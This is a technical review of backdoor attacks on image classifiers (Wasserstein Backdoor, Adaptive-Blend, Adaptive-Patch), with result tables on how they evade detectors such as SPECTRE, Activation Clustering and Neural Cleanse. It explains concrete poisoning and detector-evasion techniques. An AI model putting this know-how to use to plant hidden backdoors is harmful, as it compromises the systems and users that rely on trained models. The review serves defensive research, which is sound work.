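Doan and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes.

| Dataset | All-to-one: clean accuracy / attack success | All-to-all: clean accuracy / attack success |
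|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% / 99% | 99% / 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% / 99% | 94% / 94% |
| GTSRB | 99% / 99% | 99% / 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 57% / 99% | 58% / 58% |

The all-to-all success rate on TinyImageNet is only 58%, but this matches the clean accuracy, which is roughly the maximum for an all-to-all attack. WaNet and LIRA reached 58% and 59% on the same task.

The distances between triggered and clean features show how well the penalty worked. The "clean" column gives the distance between two random subsets of the clean data.

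| Dataset and attack type | Clean | WaNet | LIRA | Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed about two thirds or more of the distance, and most of that reduction evidently lasted through Stage II. But the remaining distance is three to five times what chance differences between clean images produce. Doan and colleagues do not say how they estimated these figures. If they used DSWD, the table measures the same quantity they trained the attack to reduce, and gives little information about the other 502 dimensions.

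Activation Clustering uses the whole feature vector to split samples into two groups. Doan and colleagues scored this split with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect split and 0 is no better than chance. The table also gives the success rates of the two stealthier attacks.

| Network and dataset | BadNets | Adversarial Embedding: index / attack success | Wasserstein Backdoor: index / attack success |
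|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 / 76.4% | 0.038 / 99.8% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 / 91.4% | 0.014 / 99.7% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 / 96.2% | 0.0002 / 99.9% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 / 74.3% | 0.101 / 99.9% |

The two attacks differed most clearly with the VGG network on GTSRB, where the clustering method found much of Adversarial Embedding's poison (index 0.642) but almost none of Wasserstein Backdoor's (0.101). With VGG on CIFAR-10, the method found almost none of either attack's poison. Wasserstein Backdoor also had the higher success rate in all four settings, so a weaker backdoor does not explain its low scores.

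Doan and colleagues did not report this index for WaNet. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured it at 0.99 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*. This supports the view that WaNet's triggered pictures form a separate group.

A low index shows only that k-means did not separate the clean and triggered features. The two sets can still differ in ways that a better method would detect, and the distances in the earlier table suggest that they do.

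The Spectral Signatures test is weaker evidence that triggered and clean features match. The scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered pictures overlapped, but the test compares features along only one direction, and Nguyen and Tran had reported the same overlap for WaNet.

Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models an anomaly index below 2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they scored even lower than clean models. This also suggests that the noise varies from picture to picture. If the generator had produced one pattern for all pictures, a mask value of about 0.02 at every pixel could roughly imitate it. On a 32-by-32 picture, such a mask has a total size of about 20, compared with 16 for a 4-by-4 patch, so Neural Cleanse would have had a good chance of finding it. Doan and colleagues did not directly test whether noise made for one picture works on another.

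STRIP did not help, because clean and triggered pictures had similar entropies. Doan and colleagues had explained the same result for LIRA by noting that the noise depends on the picture. STRIP lays one picture over another, which also mixes their noise patterns, and the mixture generally differs from the noise the generator would make for the blended picture. Fine-Pruning did not help either, because removing neurons never lowered attack success much faster than clean accuracy.

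The Wasserstein Backdoor paper does not repeat the human study, so its claim that the pictures look natural is only a judgement. LIRA's result makes the claim plausible, but LIRA's noise limit was half as large.

*DSBA* (2026) pursues the same goal in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from pictures without labels. In a plot of the two directions in which the features vary most, its triggered and clean pictures form one cluster, while those of an earlier attack, BadEncoder, form two. Like Spectral Signatures, such a plot doesn't reveal gaps in directions with less variation.

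### What control of the training makes possible

The generator needs the classifier's current features and last-layer weights at every step. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset has neither, because the victim's network does not exist yet. Wasserstein Backdoor also gives clean and triggered images equal weight throughout training, and an attacker who controls only the data could not poison that much of it unnoticed.

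Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the network an attacker has to control. They started from a clean model and let each attack change only the last layer, which on CIFAR-10 holds about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. The success rates of WaNet and BadNets both fell from 99% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both attacks depend on the earlier layers to gather triggered pictures into a cluster, which the last layer then labels.

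Zhang and colleagues' own attack works within this restriction. It extends the target class's boundary into the gaps between classes, then computes faint noise that pushes a picture's features into the gap. It succeeded on all CIFAR-10 test pictures, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.48. They concede that attacks such as Wasserstein Backdoor may hide better in the features, though they did not test this. An attacker who can change every layer can apparently hide the trigger's features more thoroughly than one who can change only the final boundary.

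The attacker's control of training also changes which detectors the victim can use. Someone who buys a finished model has no training set to search with Activation Clustering, but could still store incoming pictures and look for odd groups among their features, as Doan and colleagues envisage. This defence would work only if the attacker had used the trigger several times, and feature matching undermines it more than any other.

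In theory, an attacker who controls the training can go further. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier construction for a simple network that learns only the weights on randomly chosen features. Finding its backdoor is as hard as solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend this kind of guarantee to modern networks. Wasserstein Backdoor has no such guarantee, and the evidence for its stealth comes from the detectors that researchers have tried against it.

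### Does similarity between the tasks explain the evasion?

Tang and colleagues, some of whom had developed SCAn, propose a general reason why some backdoors are harder to find. They describe a task as a probability distribution over pairs of pictures and labels. The ordinary task contains clean pictures with correct labels, and the backdoor task adds triggered pictures with the attacker's label. The backdoor distance is

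d = max over h of (average of h(x, y) in the backdoor task − average of h(x, y) in the ordinary task)

where h can be any function that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. If 9% of the pairs in the backdoor task are triggered pictures that never occur in the ordinary one, the best h gives those pairs a 1 and all others a 0, and d is 0.09.

To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide d by the share of pictures that the backdoor applies to and by β, which sets how often triggered pictures appear relative to their originals. The result is close to 1 if the triggered pictures and their labels are foreign to the ordinary task. An attacker can lower it by using triggered pictures that could plausibly occur in normal use, or by keeping the model's output probabilities on those pictures close to a clean model's. Tang and colleagues think Wasserstein Backdoor mainly lowers it in the second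 way, because similar features lead to similar outputs.

Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a small distance limits how much the model's outputs on triggered pictures can differ from a clean model's. It also limits how clearly a standard statistical test can separate the features, but this second limit rises with the number of pictures tested, so a defender who collects more triggered pictures can still separate them. For the weights, they proved only that a large distance forces a large change, so a small distance allows a small change but doesn't guarantee one.

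Tang and colleagues trained Wasserstein Backdoor models on CIFAR-10 with a trigger for a single source class. With 500 poisoned pictures, the normalised distance was 0.67, against 0.98 for BadNets, and the attack success rate was 83.4%, against 99.97%. With 25, the success rate fell to 7.7%, against 38.9% for BadNets. They infer that matching the features may make the trigger harder to learn. Doan and colleagues saw no such loss of attack success, but they had trained on triggered pictures without these restrictions.

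For each attack, Tang and colleagues also tested how well six detectors could tell 200 backdoored models from 200 clean ones. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 50%. TSA is Tang and colleagues' own attack, designed to have a small backdoor distance. Its trigger moves pictures close to a class boundary, but not so far that a clean model would change their label.

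| Detector | What it examines | BadNets | Wasserstein Backdoor | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-ARM | Reconstructed triggers, as in Neural Cleanse | 100% | 79.5% | 59.25% |
| MNTD | Outputs on specially chosen inputs | 100% | 86% | 51.25% |
| ABS | Single neurons that can change the label | 100% | 59.75% | 51% |
| TND | Similarity between changes that mislead the model on all pictures and on one | 100% | 67% | 48.75% |
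| SCAn | Two groups within a class's features | 100% | 70.25% | 63.25% |
| Activation Clustering | Two groups within a class's features | 98% | 59.75% | 55.25% |

Activation Clustering did little better than guessing, which agrees with the 2021 results, but MNTD classified 86% of the models correctly. Wasserstein Backdoor's penalty acts only on the features of clean and triggered pictures, and MNTD can query a model with inputs that are neither. K-ARM, which uses a stronger trigger search than Neural Cleanse, scored 79.5%, so evading Neural Cleanse does not mean the attack reliably evades trigger searches in general.

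To link these results to the theory, Tang and colleagues define an attack's detectability as twice the amount by which the best detector beats 50%. Wasserstein Backdoor's detectability on CIFAR-10 is 0.72, close to its distance of 0.67. Over six attacks and four datasets, the correlation between detectability and distance was 0.98. But four of the attacks score nearly 1 on both measures, so the correlation depends largely on the differences between that group, Wasserstein Backdoor and TSA. A better test used TSA alone, varying its distance over nine settings, and also found a correlation of 0.98.

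The individual distances are less reliable than these correlations suggest. Tang and colleagues estimate that Wasserstein Backdoor's triggered pictures are about 55 times less likely in normal use than their originals. With that figure and 500 poisoned pictures, their theorem implies a normalised distance of at least 0.74, but they report 0.67. The theory gives a plausible ranking of the attacks, but detectability as they define it also depends on which detectors exist, so a better detector could raise it without any change in the backdoor.

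## Adaptive-Blend: reducing feature separation through the data alone

Wasserstein Backdoor requires access to the network during training. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only the data can avoid feature separation. If not, Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and similar detectors could rely on that separation whenever the victim trains the model.

Qi and colleagues started with six existing attacks, including BadNets, Blend and ISSBA, and tested each with 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures given the target label. In every case, the poisoned pictures separated from the clean ones in feature space, and SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of them. Blend separated least, with a silhouette score of 0.26, against 0.47 for BadNets and 0.39 for ISSBA. They therefore kept Blend's overlay for their own attack, Adaptive-Blend, and changed how the attacker labels the poisoned pictures and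 how strong the overlay is.

### Payload and regularisation samples

In most attacks, every triggered training picture has the target label, so the network can ignore the rest of the picture. Tang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), the first version of the work that introduced SCAn. They pasted a small box onto 200 traffic signs from a single class and gave these pictures the target label. After training, adding the box to pictures from all classes made the network assign 54.6% of them to the target class. When they pasted the box onto pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network gave at least 98.7% of them the target label.

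To weaken this link, Tang and colleagues added "cover images", which came from selected classes and carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The trigger then worked mainly on the source class the attacker had chosen. In one model, 97% of triggered images from the source class received the target label, compared with 12.1% from the other classes.

Adaptive-Blend uses the same idea without choosing a source class. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures from all classes and divides them at random into two groups. Payload samples receive the target label and plant the backdoor. Regularisation samples keep their correct labels and limit how strongly the network can respond to the trigger. With y for the correct label and t for the target class, the label of a triggered picture is

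t with probability 1 − η, and y with probability η

Adaptive-Blend sets η to 0.5. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker alters 0.6% of the training set (150 payload and 150 regularisation samples) but gives the target label to only half of the altered pictures.

Suppose the target class is "airplane", and the training set contains two trucks with the overlay, one labelled "airplane" and the other "truck". If the network learns a signal for the overlay strong enough to outweigh the features of any truck, it will classify both as "airplane" and get the second wrong. Because the attacker split the pictures at random, no simple rule predicts which triggered trucks are labelled "airplane". To fit all the labels, the network has to combine the trigger with details of the individual pictures. Qi and colleagues expected the payload samples' features to therefore mix the trigger with the original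 object, and so to lie closer to those of clean pictures.

*Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) describes a similar attack from the same period. The attack also leaves some triggered pictures correctly labeled, but the probability of this varies by picture. It is meant to stop the network from overfitting the backdoor. According to Qi and colleagues, its inventors tested it only against STRIP and Neural Cleanse, neither of which relies on feature separation.

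### Weaker triggers in training than in the attack

Regularisation samples also make the backdoor less reliable, because they teach the network to ignore the trigger. Adaptive-Blend uses a stronger trigger in the attack than in training, mainly to compensate for this. Chen and colleagues had already done the same with Blend, but their aim was to make the overlay in the training images harder for people inspecting the dataset to see.

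Qi and colleagues divided the Hello Kitty overlay into a four-by-four grid of 16 pieces. Each poisoned training picture receives a random half of the pieces at an opacity of 0.15, so the overlay's mean opacity is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. In the attack, all 16 pieces appear at an opacity of 0.20, which makes the trigger about 2.7 times as strong. Tajalli and colleagues later found the same ratio in the total pixel change, which averaged 87 in training and 232 in the attack.

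For example, if a pixel has the value 100 in the truck image and 250 in the cartoon, it becomes 122.5 in training when its piece of the overlay is present and stays at 100 otherwise. In the attack, it becomes 130.

A simplified calculation shows why the difference in strength helps. Suppose the network's score for a clean truck is 6 points higher for "truck" than for "airplane". Half of the triggered trucks are labelled "truck" and half "airplane", so a network that does not memorise individual pictures does best if the training overlay adds about 6 points to "airplane", making the two labels equally likely. If the effect grows in proportion to the opacity, the full overlay adds 16 points, and "airplane" wins by 10. Real networks do memorise pictures, and their response is not proportional to opacity, but the experiments below show that the weaker training trigger does raise the attack success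 rate.

The poisoned pictures differ because each shows a random choice of pieces. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 pieces out of 16, and two poisoned pictures share four pieces on average. Qi and colleagues expected this variety to scatter the pictures in feature space rather than cluster them. Researchers now often test defences with these settings. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) still uses the same two opacities and shows half of the 16 pieces.

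Adaptive-Blend does much less than WaNet or BppAttack to hide the trigger from people. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.9 decibels for triggered test pictures, almost the same as for Blend. The poisoned training pictures were less distorted, at 26.4 decibels, but WaNet's reached 31.5.

### The main test on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 and averaged all results over three runs. They told Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE the true number of payload samples, which a real defender would have to guess. They also trained models with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the detector.

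The table shows what share of the poisoned pictures with the target label each detector removed. The second-to-last column gives the result for Blend with 300 poisoned pictures, the same number that Adaptive-Blend alters in total.

| Detector | Blend, 150 pictures | Blend, 300 pictures | Adaptive-Blend, 150 payload samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 67.0% | 13.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 85.3% | 0% |
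| SCAn | 0% | 94.7% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 98.7% | 6.9% |

SPECTRE removes 225 pictures here, 1.5 times the number of payload samples, all from the class it ranks as most suspicious. Against Blend, about 145 of the removed pictures were poisoned, compared with about 10 against Adaptive-Blend. That is 6.9% of the Adaptive-Blend payload samples, hardly better than the roughly 4.4% that SPECTRE would have removed by picking 225 pictures from the target class at random.

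The difference carries over to models retrained after SPECTRE had cleaned the dataset, where Blend's attack success rate was 5.7% and Adaptive-Blend's was 69.0%. The silhouette score of the target class was also lower for Adaptive-Blend, at 0.11 compared with 0.26 for Blend. Tajalli and colleagues later found a similar drop, from 0.276 to 0.149, with a larger network.

The zeros for Activation Clustering and SCAn are weaker evidence, because neither detector removed any of the 150 ordinary Blend pictures either. Activation Clustering deletes a group only if it contains less than 35% of the class, and in that test it deleted nothing, clean or poisoned. Both detectors found most of the poison when Blend used 300 pictures, but that version has twice as many mislabeled pictures as Adaptive-Blend. Their zeros against Adaptive-Blend could therefore be due to the small number of payload samples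 alone, whereas SPECTRE easily detected Blend at the same number.

The fairer comparison depends on what limits the attacker. Qi and colleagues prefer to match the number of payload samples, because regularisation samples have correct labels and cannot plant a backdoor by themselves. If the attacker can alter only a fixed number of pictures, the natural comparison is with the 300-picture version of Blend. SPECTRE's result is almost the same in both comparisons.

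Adaptive-Blend's stealth makes its backdoor weaker, so Blend is more effective against a victim who does not search the training data. Without any defence, Adaptive-Blend's attack success rate was 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for Blend with 150 pictures and 95.3% with 300. Adaptive-Blend hardly affected clean accuracy, which was 91.6%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained without poison.

A single counterexample shows that separation is not inevitable, and Qi and colleagues urged designers of defences to be cautious about assuming it. Some later designers have tested their detectors against attacks that reduce separation. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* includes Adaptive-Blend as an adaptive attack because the paper's detection method assumes that backdoor and ordinary features can be separated.

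### What each part contributes

To find out whether both parts of the design are necessary, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version, with 150 payload samples | Attack success without defence | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weaker, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularisation samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
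| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The regularisation samples account for most of the attack's stealth, but on their own they weaken the backdoor so much that it works on only about half of the triggered pictures. The weaker, varied training triggers restore much of the lost success rate and also make the poisoned samples harder to find. When these triggers were used without regularisation samples, SPECTRE missed about 49 of the 150 payload samples, which were too few to plant a strong backdoor in the retrained model.

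Adaptive-Blend's lower attack success does not explain its stealth. When Qi and colleagues used only 50 poisoned images for Blend, its attack success rate fell to 69.7%, below Adaptive-Blend's 76.5%, but SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned images.

The choice of cover images, which keep their correct labels, also matters. In Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack, the cover images come from particular classes, and SPECTRE removed every payload sample even when there were only 50. When Qi and colleagues gave this attack a varied set of weaker training triggers, SPECTRE still removed between 90.0% and 99.3% of the payload samples. This is probably because the network can still learn a simple rule, "source class plus trigger means target class", which groups the payload samples together. Adaptive-Blend splits the images at random, so the network cannot learn such a rule.

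The principle also worked with a third kind of trigger, a set of separate pixels that other researchers had designed for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model. Adding regularisation samples cut the proportion of poisoned samples SPECTRE caught from 64.0% to 10.0%, but it also cut attack success from 87.7% to 73.8%. This trade-off was similar to the one for the overlay.

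More regularisation samples shift that trade-off further. With 450 regularisation samples and the same 150 payload samples, SPECTRE removed none of the payload, but attack success without a defence dropped to 56.5%. Even random removal from the target class would be expected to catch some payload samples, which suggests that SPECTRE removed samples from the wrong class.

### How many payload samples the attack can use

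Adaptive-Blend works only within a limited range of poisoning rates. Attack success was 18.1% with 50 payload samples and 50 regularisation samples, and 58.2% with 100 of each. Its stealth degraded significantly as the number of payload samples approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that a pattern in so many pictures becomes statistically prominent, and the network learns a strong signal for it despite the regularisation.

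Using fewer payload samples also makes the poison harder to find for a purely statistical reason. The gap between clean and poisoned features adds variance to a class in proportion to ε(1 − ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the class. If a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean pictures, adding 150 payload samples makes ε 2.9%, and adding 1,000 makes it 16.7%. With the same distance between the groups, 1,000 samples would add about five times as much variance as 150.

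### Other datasets and networks

Qi and colleagues repeated the test on GTSRB and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with much larger images. They also tried two other network designs on CIFAR-10 but published no Blend results for them. The table shows the share of payload samples removed.

| Setting | Attack success: Blend / Adaptive-Blend | Spectral Signatures: Blend / Adaptive-Blend | SPECTRE: Blend / Adaptive-Blend |
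|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-20 | 86.4% / 82.2% | 70.9% / 43.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-20 | 93.1% / 60.8% | 21.4% / 7.1% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | – / 74.0% | – / 59.3% | – / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | – / 72.2% | – / 3.3% | – / 0% |

The main result is clearest on Imagenette, where SPECTRE removed all of Blend's poison and none of Adaptive-Blend's. The gap in attack success was also largest there, with Adaptive-Blend more than 30 percentage points below Blend. Both attacks used random noise on this dataset because the cartoon overlay was too weak for its larger pictures.

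On GTSRB, SPECTRE detected none of the Adaptive-Blend pictures, but this is weak evidence of stealth because it detected none of the ordinary Blend pictures either. Activation Clustering provides better evidence, since it removed 84.8% of Blend's poisoned pictures and none of Adaptive-Blend's. Spectral Signatures still removed 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend payload, but it also discarded 17.9% of the clean pictures.

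With VGG-16, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of the payload samples and only 4.3% of the clean pictures, so the two evidently still differed in that network. SPECTRE, the stronger detector in most of these tests, found none of the payload samples. It may have picked the wrong class, which Spectral Signatures cannot do because it removes pictures from every class. Qi and colleagues do not report how well the attack worked after retraining on this cleaned dataset. The backdoor may have been much weaker, because only about 61 payload samples would have remained, and the attack had hardly worked with 50 on ResNet-20.

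A newer feature-based detector therefore does not always make an older one unnecessary. On VGG-16 and GTSRB, the 2018 method found poison that SPECTRE missed completely.

### Other kinds of defence, and Adaptive-Patch

Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend to evade tests on features, but they tried it against defences that use other evidence as well. They also tested a second attack, Adaptive-Patch, which applies the same principles to small patches. Each triggered training picture carries one of four semi-transparent patches, and each triggered test picture carries two opaque ones. Of the triggered training pictures, 300 are regularisation samples, which keep their correct labels, and 150 are payload samples.

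The STRIP row shows the share of triggered pictures that STRIP caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. The other rows show attack success after the defence.

| Defence | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | BadNets | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without defence | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| STRIP, searching the training set | 17.3% | 0.7% | 100% | 21.3% |
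| STRIP, filtering test pictures | 14.3% | 7.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Neural Cleanse, followed by repair | 87.5% | 72.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 78.1% | 77.5% | 88.9% | 99.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 4.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 19.5% |

STRIP flagged Adaptive-Blend's pictures less often than clean ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that the regularisation samples weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, so the model's predictions become uncertain when another picture covers the trigger. But STRIP was already little better than chance against ordinary Blend.

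Retraining with the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed barely affected either Blend or Adaptive-Blend. Adaptive-Blend apparently resists this defence because its overlay covers the whole picture, not because of the regularisation samples.

Neural Attention Distillation was the only one of these defences to disable most of Adaptive-Blend's backdoor. It lowered attack success from 76.5% to 9.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 81.2%. A company with enough clean data to retrain might accept a smaller loss, but a drop of ten percentage points would make the model much less useful. Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy even further, to 76.9%, and left the backdoor intact.

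Anti-Backdoor Learning, another defence in the comparison, isolates the 1% of training pictures that the network fits most closely, on the assumption that networks learn backdoors especially fast. None of the pictures it isolated was an Adaptive-Blend payload sample. It also had little success with the older attacks. For BadNets, only 4.2% of the pictures it isolated were poisoned.

Adaptive-Patch's poisoned samples were even harder to separate from clean ones by their features than Adaptive-Blend's, and its backdoor was stronger. Its silhouette score was 0.09, SPECTRE removed none of its payload samples, and attack success after retraining was 94.8%. When Qi and colleagues used the same patches without regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload samples. However, the two opaque patches are easy to see, and the table shows that Neural Cleanse and STRIP work almost as well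 against them as against BadNets. Fainter patches reduced STRIP's detection rate to 35.0%, but they also reduced attack success to 59.7%. Against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, a defender would do best to combine a search of the training data with tests of the finished model and its inputs, because each attack evades different defences.

### The separation that remains

Qi and colleagues also tested how well someone who knew which pictures were poisoned could separate the payload samples from the clean pictures. They used a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best divides two labelled groups. In their plot, Adaptive-Blend's payload samples lay much closer to the clean pictures than Blend's did, but still differed visibly from them. The plot may exaggerate this difference somewhat because it shows the same pictures used to fit the boundary. A real defender lacks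 the labels needed to find this boundary directly, but a better detector could look for the remaining difference.

The silhouette scores and dataset-cleaning tests also cover only the training pictures, which carry the weak trigger. When the attacker uses the full trigger, the difference from clean pictures can be larger. Tajalli and colleagues measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered test pictures and found 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend, against 2.08 for Blend. A defender who compares the features of incoming pictures with those of clean ones may therefore see as large a difference as with Blend.

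Whether a data-only attacker can remove the separation completely is a question that Qi and colleagues left open.

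## What independent tests found

Most of the evidence so far comes from the designers of the four attacks or rival ones. Three larger projects have since compared many attacks under the same conditions: a measurement study, a review of how researchers test defences, and a benchmark. None includes Wasserstein Backdoor.

### Measuring traces in three places

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published measurements of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Imagenette. On each dataset, they trained a ResNet18 with nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates and with the tenth once, which gave 76 backdoored models. They then repeated part of the work with VGG16 and a small vision transformer.

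The ten attacks include BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BppAttack, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Of the other four, Narcissus and Grond keep the correct labels on their poisoned images, DFST uses a style filter as its trigger, and DFBA edits the weights of a trained model without using any training data. Two members of the group had helped design Grond, but none had worked on WaNet, BppAttack or Adaptive-Blend.

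Ten measures describe how much an attack changes the input image. Some add up the pixel changes or take the largest one, while others estimate how different the picture looks. A small patch can score low on one measure and high on another. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch changes a picture less in total than BppAttack does (13.2 against 24.6, with pixel values from 0 to 1), but its largest single change is 0.81, against 0.02 for BppAttack.

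The study measures the features with the silhouette score, computed on a t-SNE map, and with DSWD, the distance Doan and colleagues devised for Wasserstein Backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues added a third measure, the Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index (CDBI), because the silhouette score treats all poisoned pictures as one group. WaNet's poisoned pictures form subgroups by original class. If its triggered trucks lie far from its triggered frogs, the larger distances within the poisoned group lower the silhouette score, even if neither subgroup is near the real airplanes.

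CDBI compares each subgroup with the target class separately. Let B be the clean pictures of the target class and P the poisoned pictures from one original class. With S for the average distance of a group's members from its centre, and M for the distance between the two centres, the index for that class is

(S(B) + S(P)) / M(B, P)

and CDBI is the average over all original classes. If the airplanes have a spread of 2, the triggered trucks have a spread of 1 and their centres are 6 apart, the value is 0.5. With the centres only 1 apart, it is 3. A higher CDBI therefore means more overlap and a better-hidden attack, whereas lower values are better for the attacker on the other measures of features and weights.

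The correction makes WaNet look less stealthy. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it has the third-lowest silhouette score of the nine attacks that poison training data, but only the seventh-highest CDBI. Part of its apparent stealth in the features comes from the scatter of its poisoned images, which fits the dispute over whether they separate from clean ones. But t-SNE's distortions also affect CDBI. On CIFAR-10, CDBI's rankings of the attacks on t-SNE maps and on raw features have a correlation of only 0.52.

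The weight measures apply to channels, the separate feature maps that each convolutional layer produces. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to a picture. The study reports the largest TAC in the last convolutional layer. UCLC is an upper bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A channel with a high UCLC can amplify a small difference. UCLC is the only measure in the study that can be computed from the model's weights alone.

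Neither is conclusive alone, because a channel can respond to the trigger without affecting the output much, or amplify everything and have nothing to do with the trigger. The TAC–UCLC Product (TUP) combines them:

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × UCLC

If the trigger changes a channel's output by 8 in the backdoored model and by 2 in the clean one, and the channel's UCLC is 0.5, the channel's TUP is 0.5 × 8 / 2 = 2. Dividing by the change in the clean model prevents a large trigger from scoring highly just because it alters many pixels.

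Tajalli and colleagues report the average TUP over the last convolutional layer, which can hide a backdoor that uses few channels. If one channel out of 512 scores 1,000 and the rest score 2, the average is only about 4. DFBA puts its backdoor into a single channel per layer. Its TAC on CIFAR-10 is 413, far above every other attack's, but its TUP of 10.2 is lower than BadNets'.

### Quiet in one place and loud in another

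The table gives the results for the features and weights of the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 models.

| Attack, poisoning rate | Attack success | Silhouette | DSWD | CDBI | UCLC | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 100% | 0.507 | 2.01 | 0.574 | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| Blend, 5% | 99.8% | 0.473 | 2.05 | 0.738 | 6.49 | 3.05 | 3.68 |
| WaNet, 5% | 98.5% | 0.382 | 1.83 | 0.641 | 6.33 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
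| WaNet, 2% | 95.3% | 0.378 | 1.62 | 0.644 | 7.68 | 14.3 | 8.56 |
| BppAttack, 5% | 99.8% | 0.500 | 1.91 | 0.640 | 9.42 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| BppAttack, 2% | 69.5% | 0.371 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 7.38 | 7.48 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive-Blend, 5% | 53.9% | 0.231 | 1.15 | 1.66 | 5.60 | 2.14 | 3.34 |
| Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.149 | 2.10 | 5.19 | 7.70 | 4.58 | 3.63 |

BppAttack changes the picture least but leaves large traces in the weights. A clean model's UCLC on CIFAR-10 is 6.09. UCLC typically varies by about 17% between training runs, so WaNet's 6.33 is within normal variation, but BppAttack's 9.42 is 55% above the clean value. At the 5% rate, BppAttack's UCLC was also 66% to 89% above the clean value on the other three datasets. Someone who bought a BppAttack model could therefore find a warning sign without any pictures, if they knew the normal UCLC for that kind of network.

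Adaptive-Blend hides much better in the features than Blend does, as measured by silhouette score and CDBI, but it changes test images just as much. Its TUP is also about the same as Blend's, so regularisation samples evidently do little to hide the backdoor in the weights.

Tajalli and colleagues compared all ten attacks by ranking the models within each dataset, from 0 for the smallest trace to 1 for the largest, and then averaging each attack's percentiles.

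| Attack | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack or family of attacks is inconspicuous in the input, the features and the weights all at once. BppAttack leaves the smallest traces in the input, Adaptive-Patch in the features, and Grond in the weights, where it was designed to hide. Grond is also the most balanced, with its weakest result near the middle of the range. WaNet and BppAttack are about as conspicuous in the weights as BadNets, which uses a visible patch. These rankings are relative, so a low percentile does not mean that a detector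 would miss the attack.

The title *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* suggests that hiding a trigger in the picture leaves a stronger trace inside the model. The evidence for this as a general rule is mixed. Across the 76 models, the average rank correlation between input and weight measures is −0.24, but the 95% interval from resampling whole attacks runs from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero.

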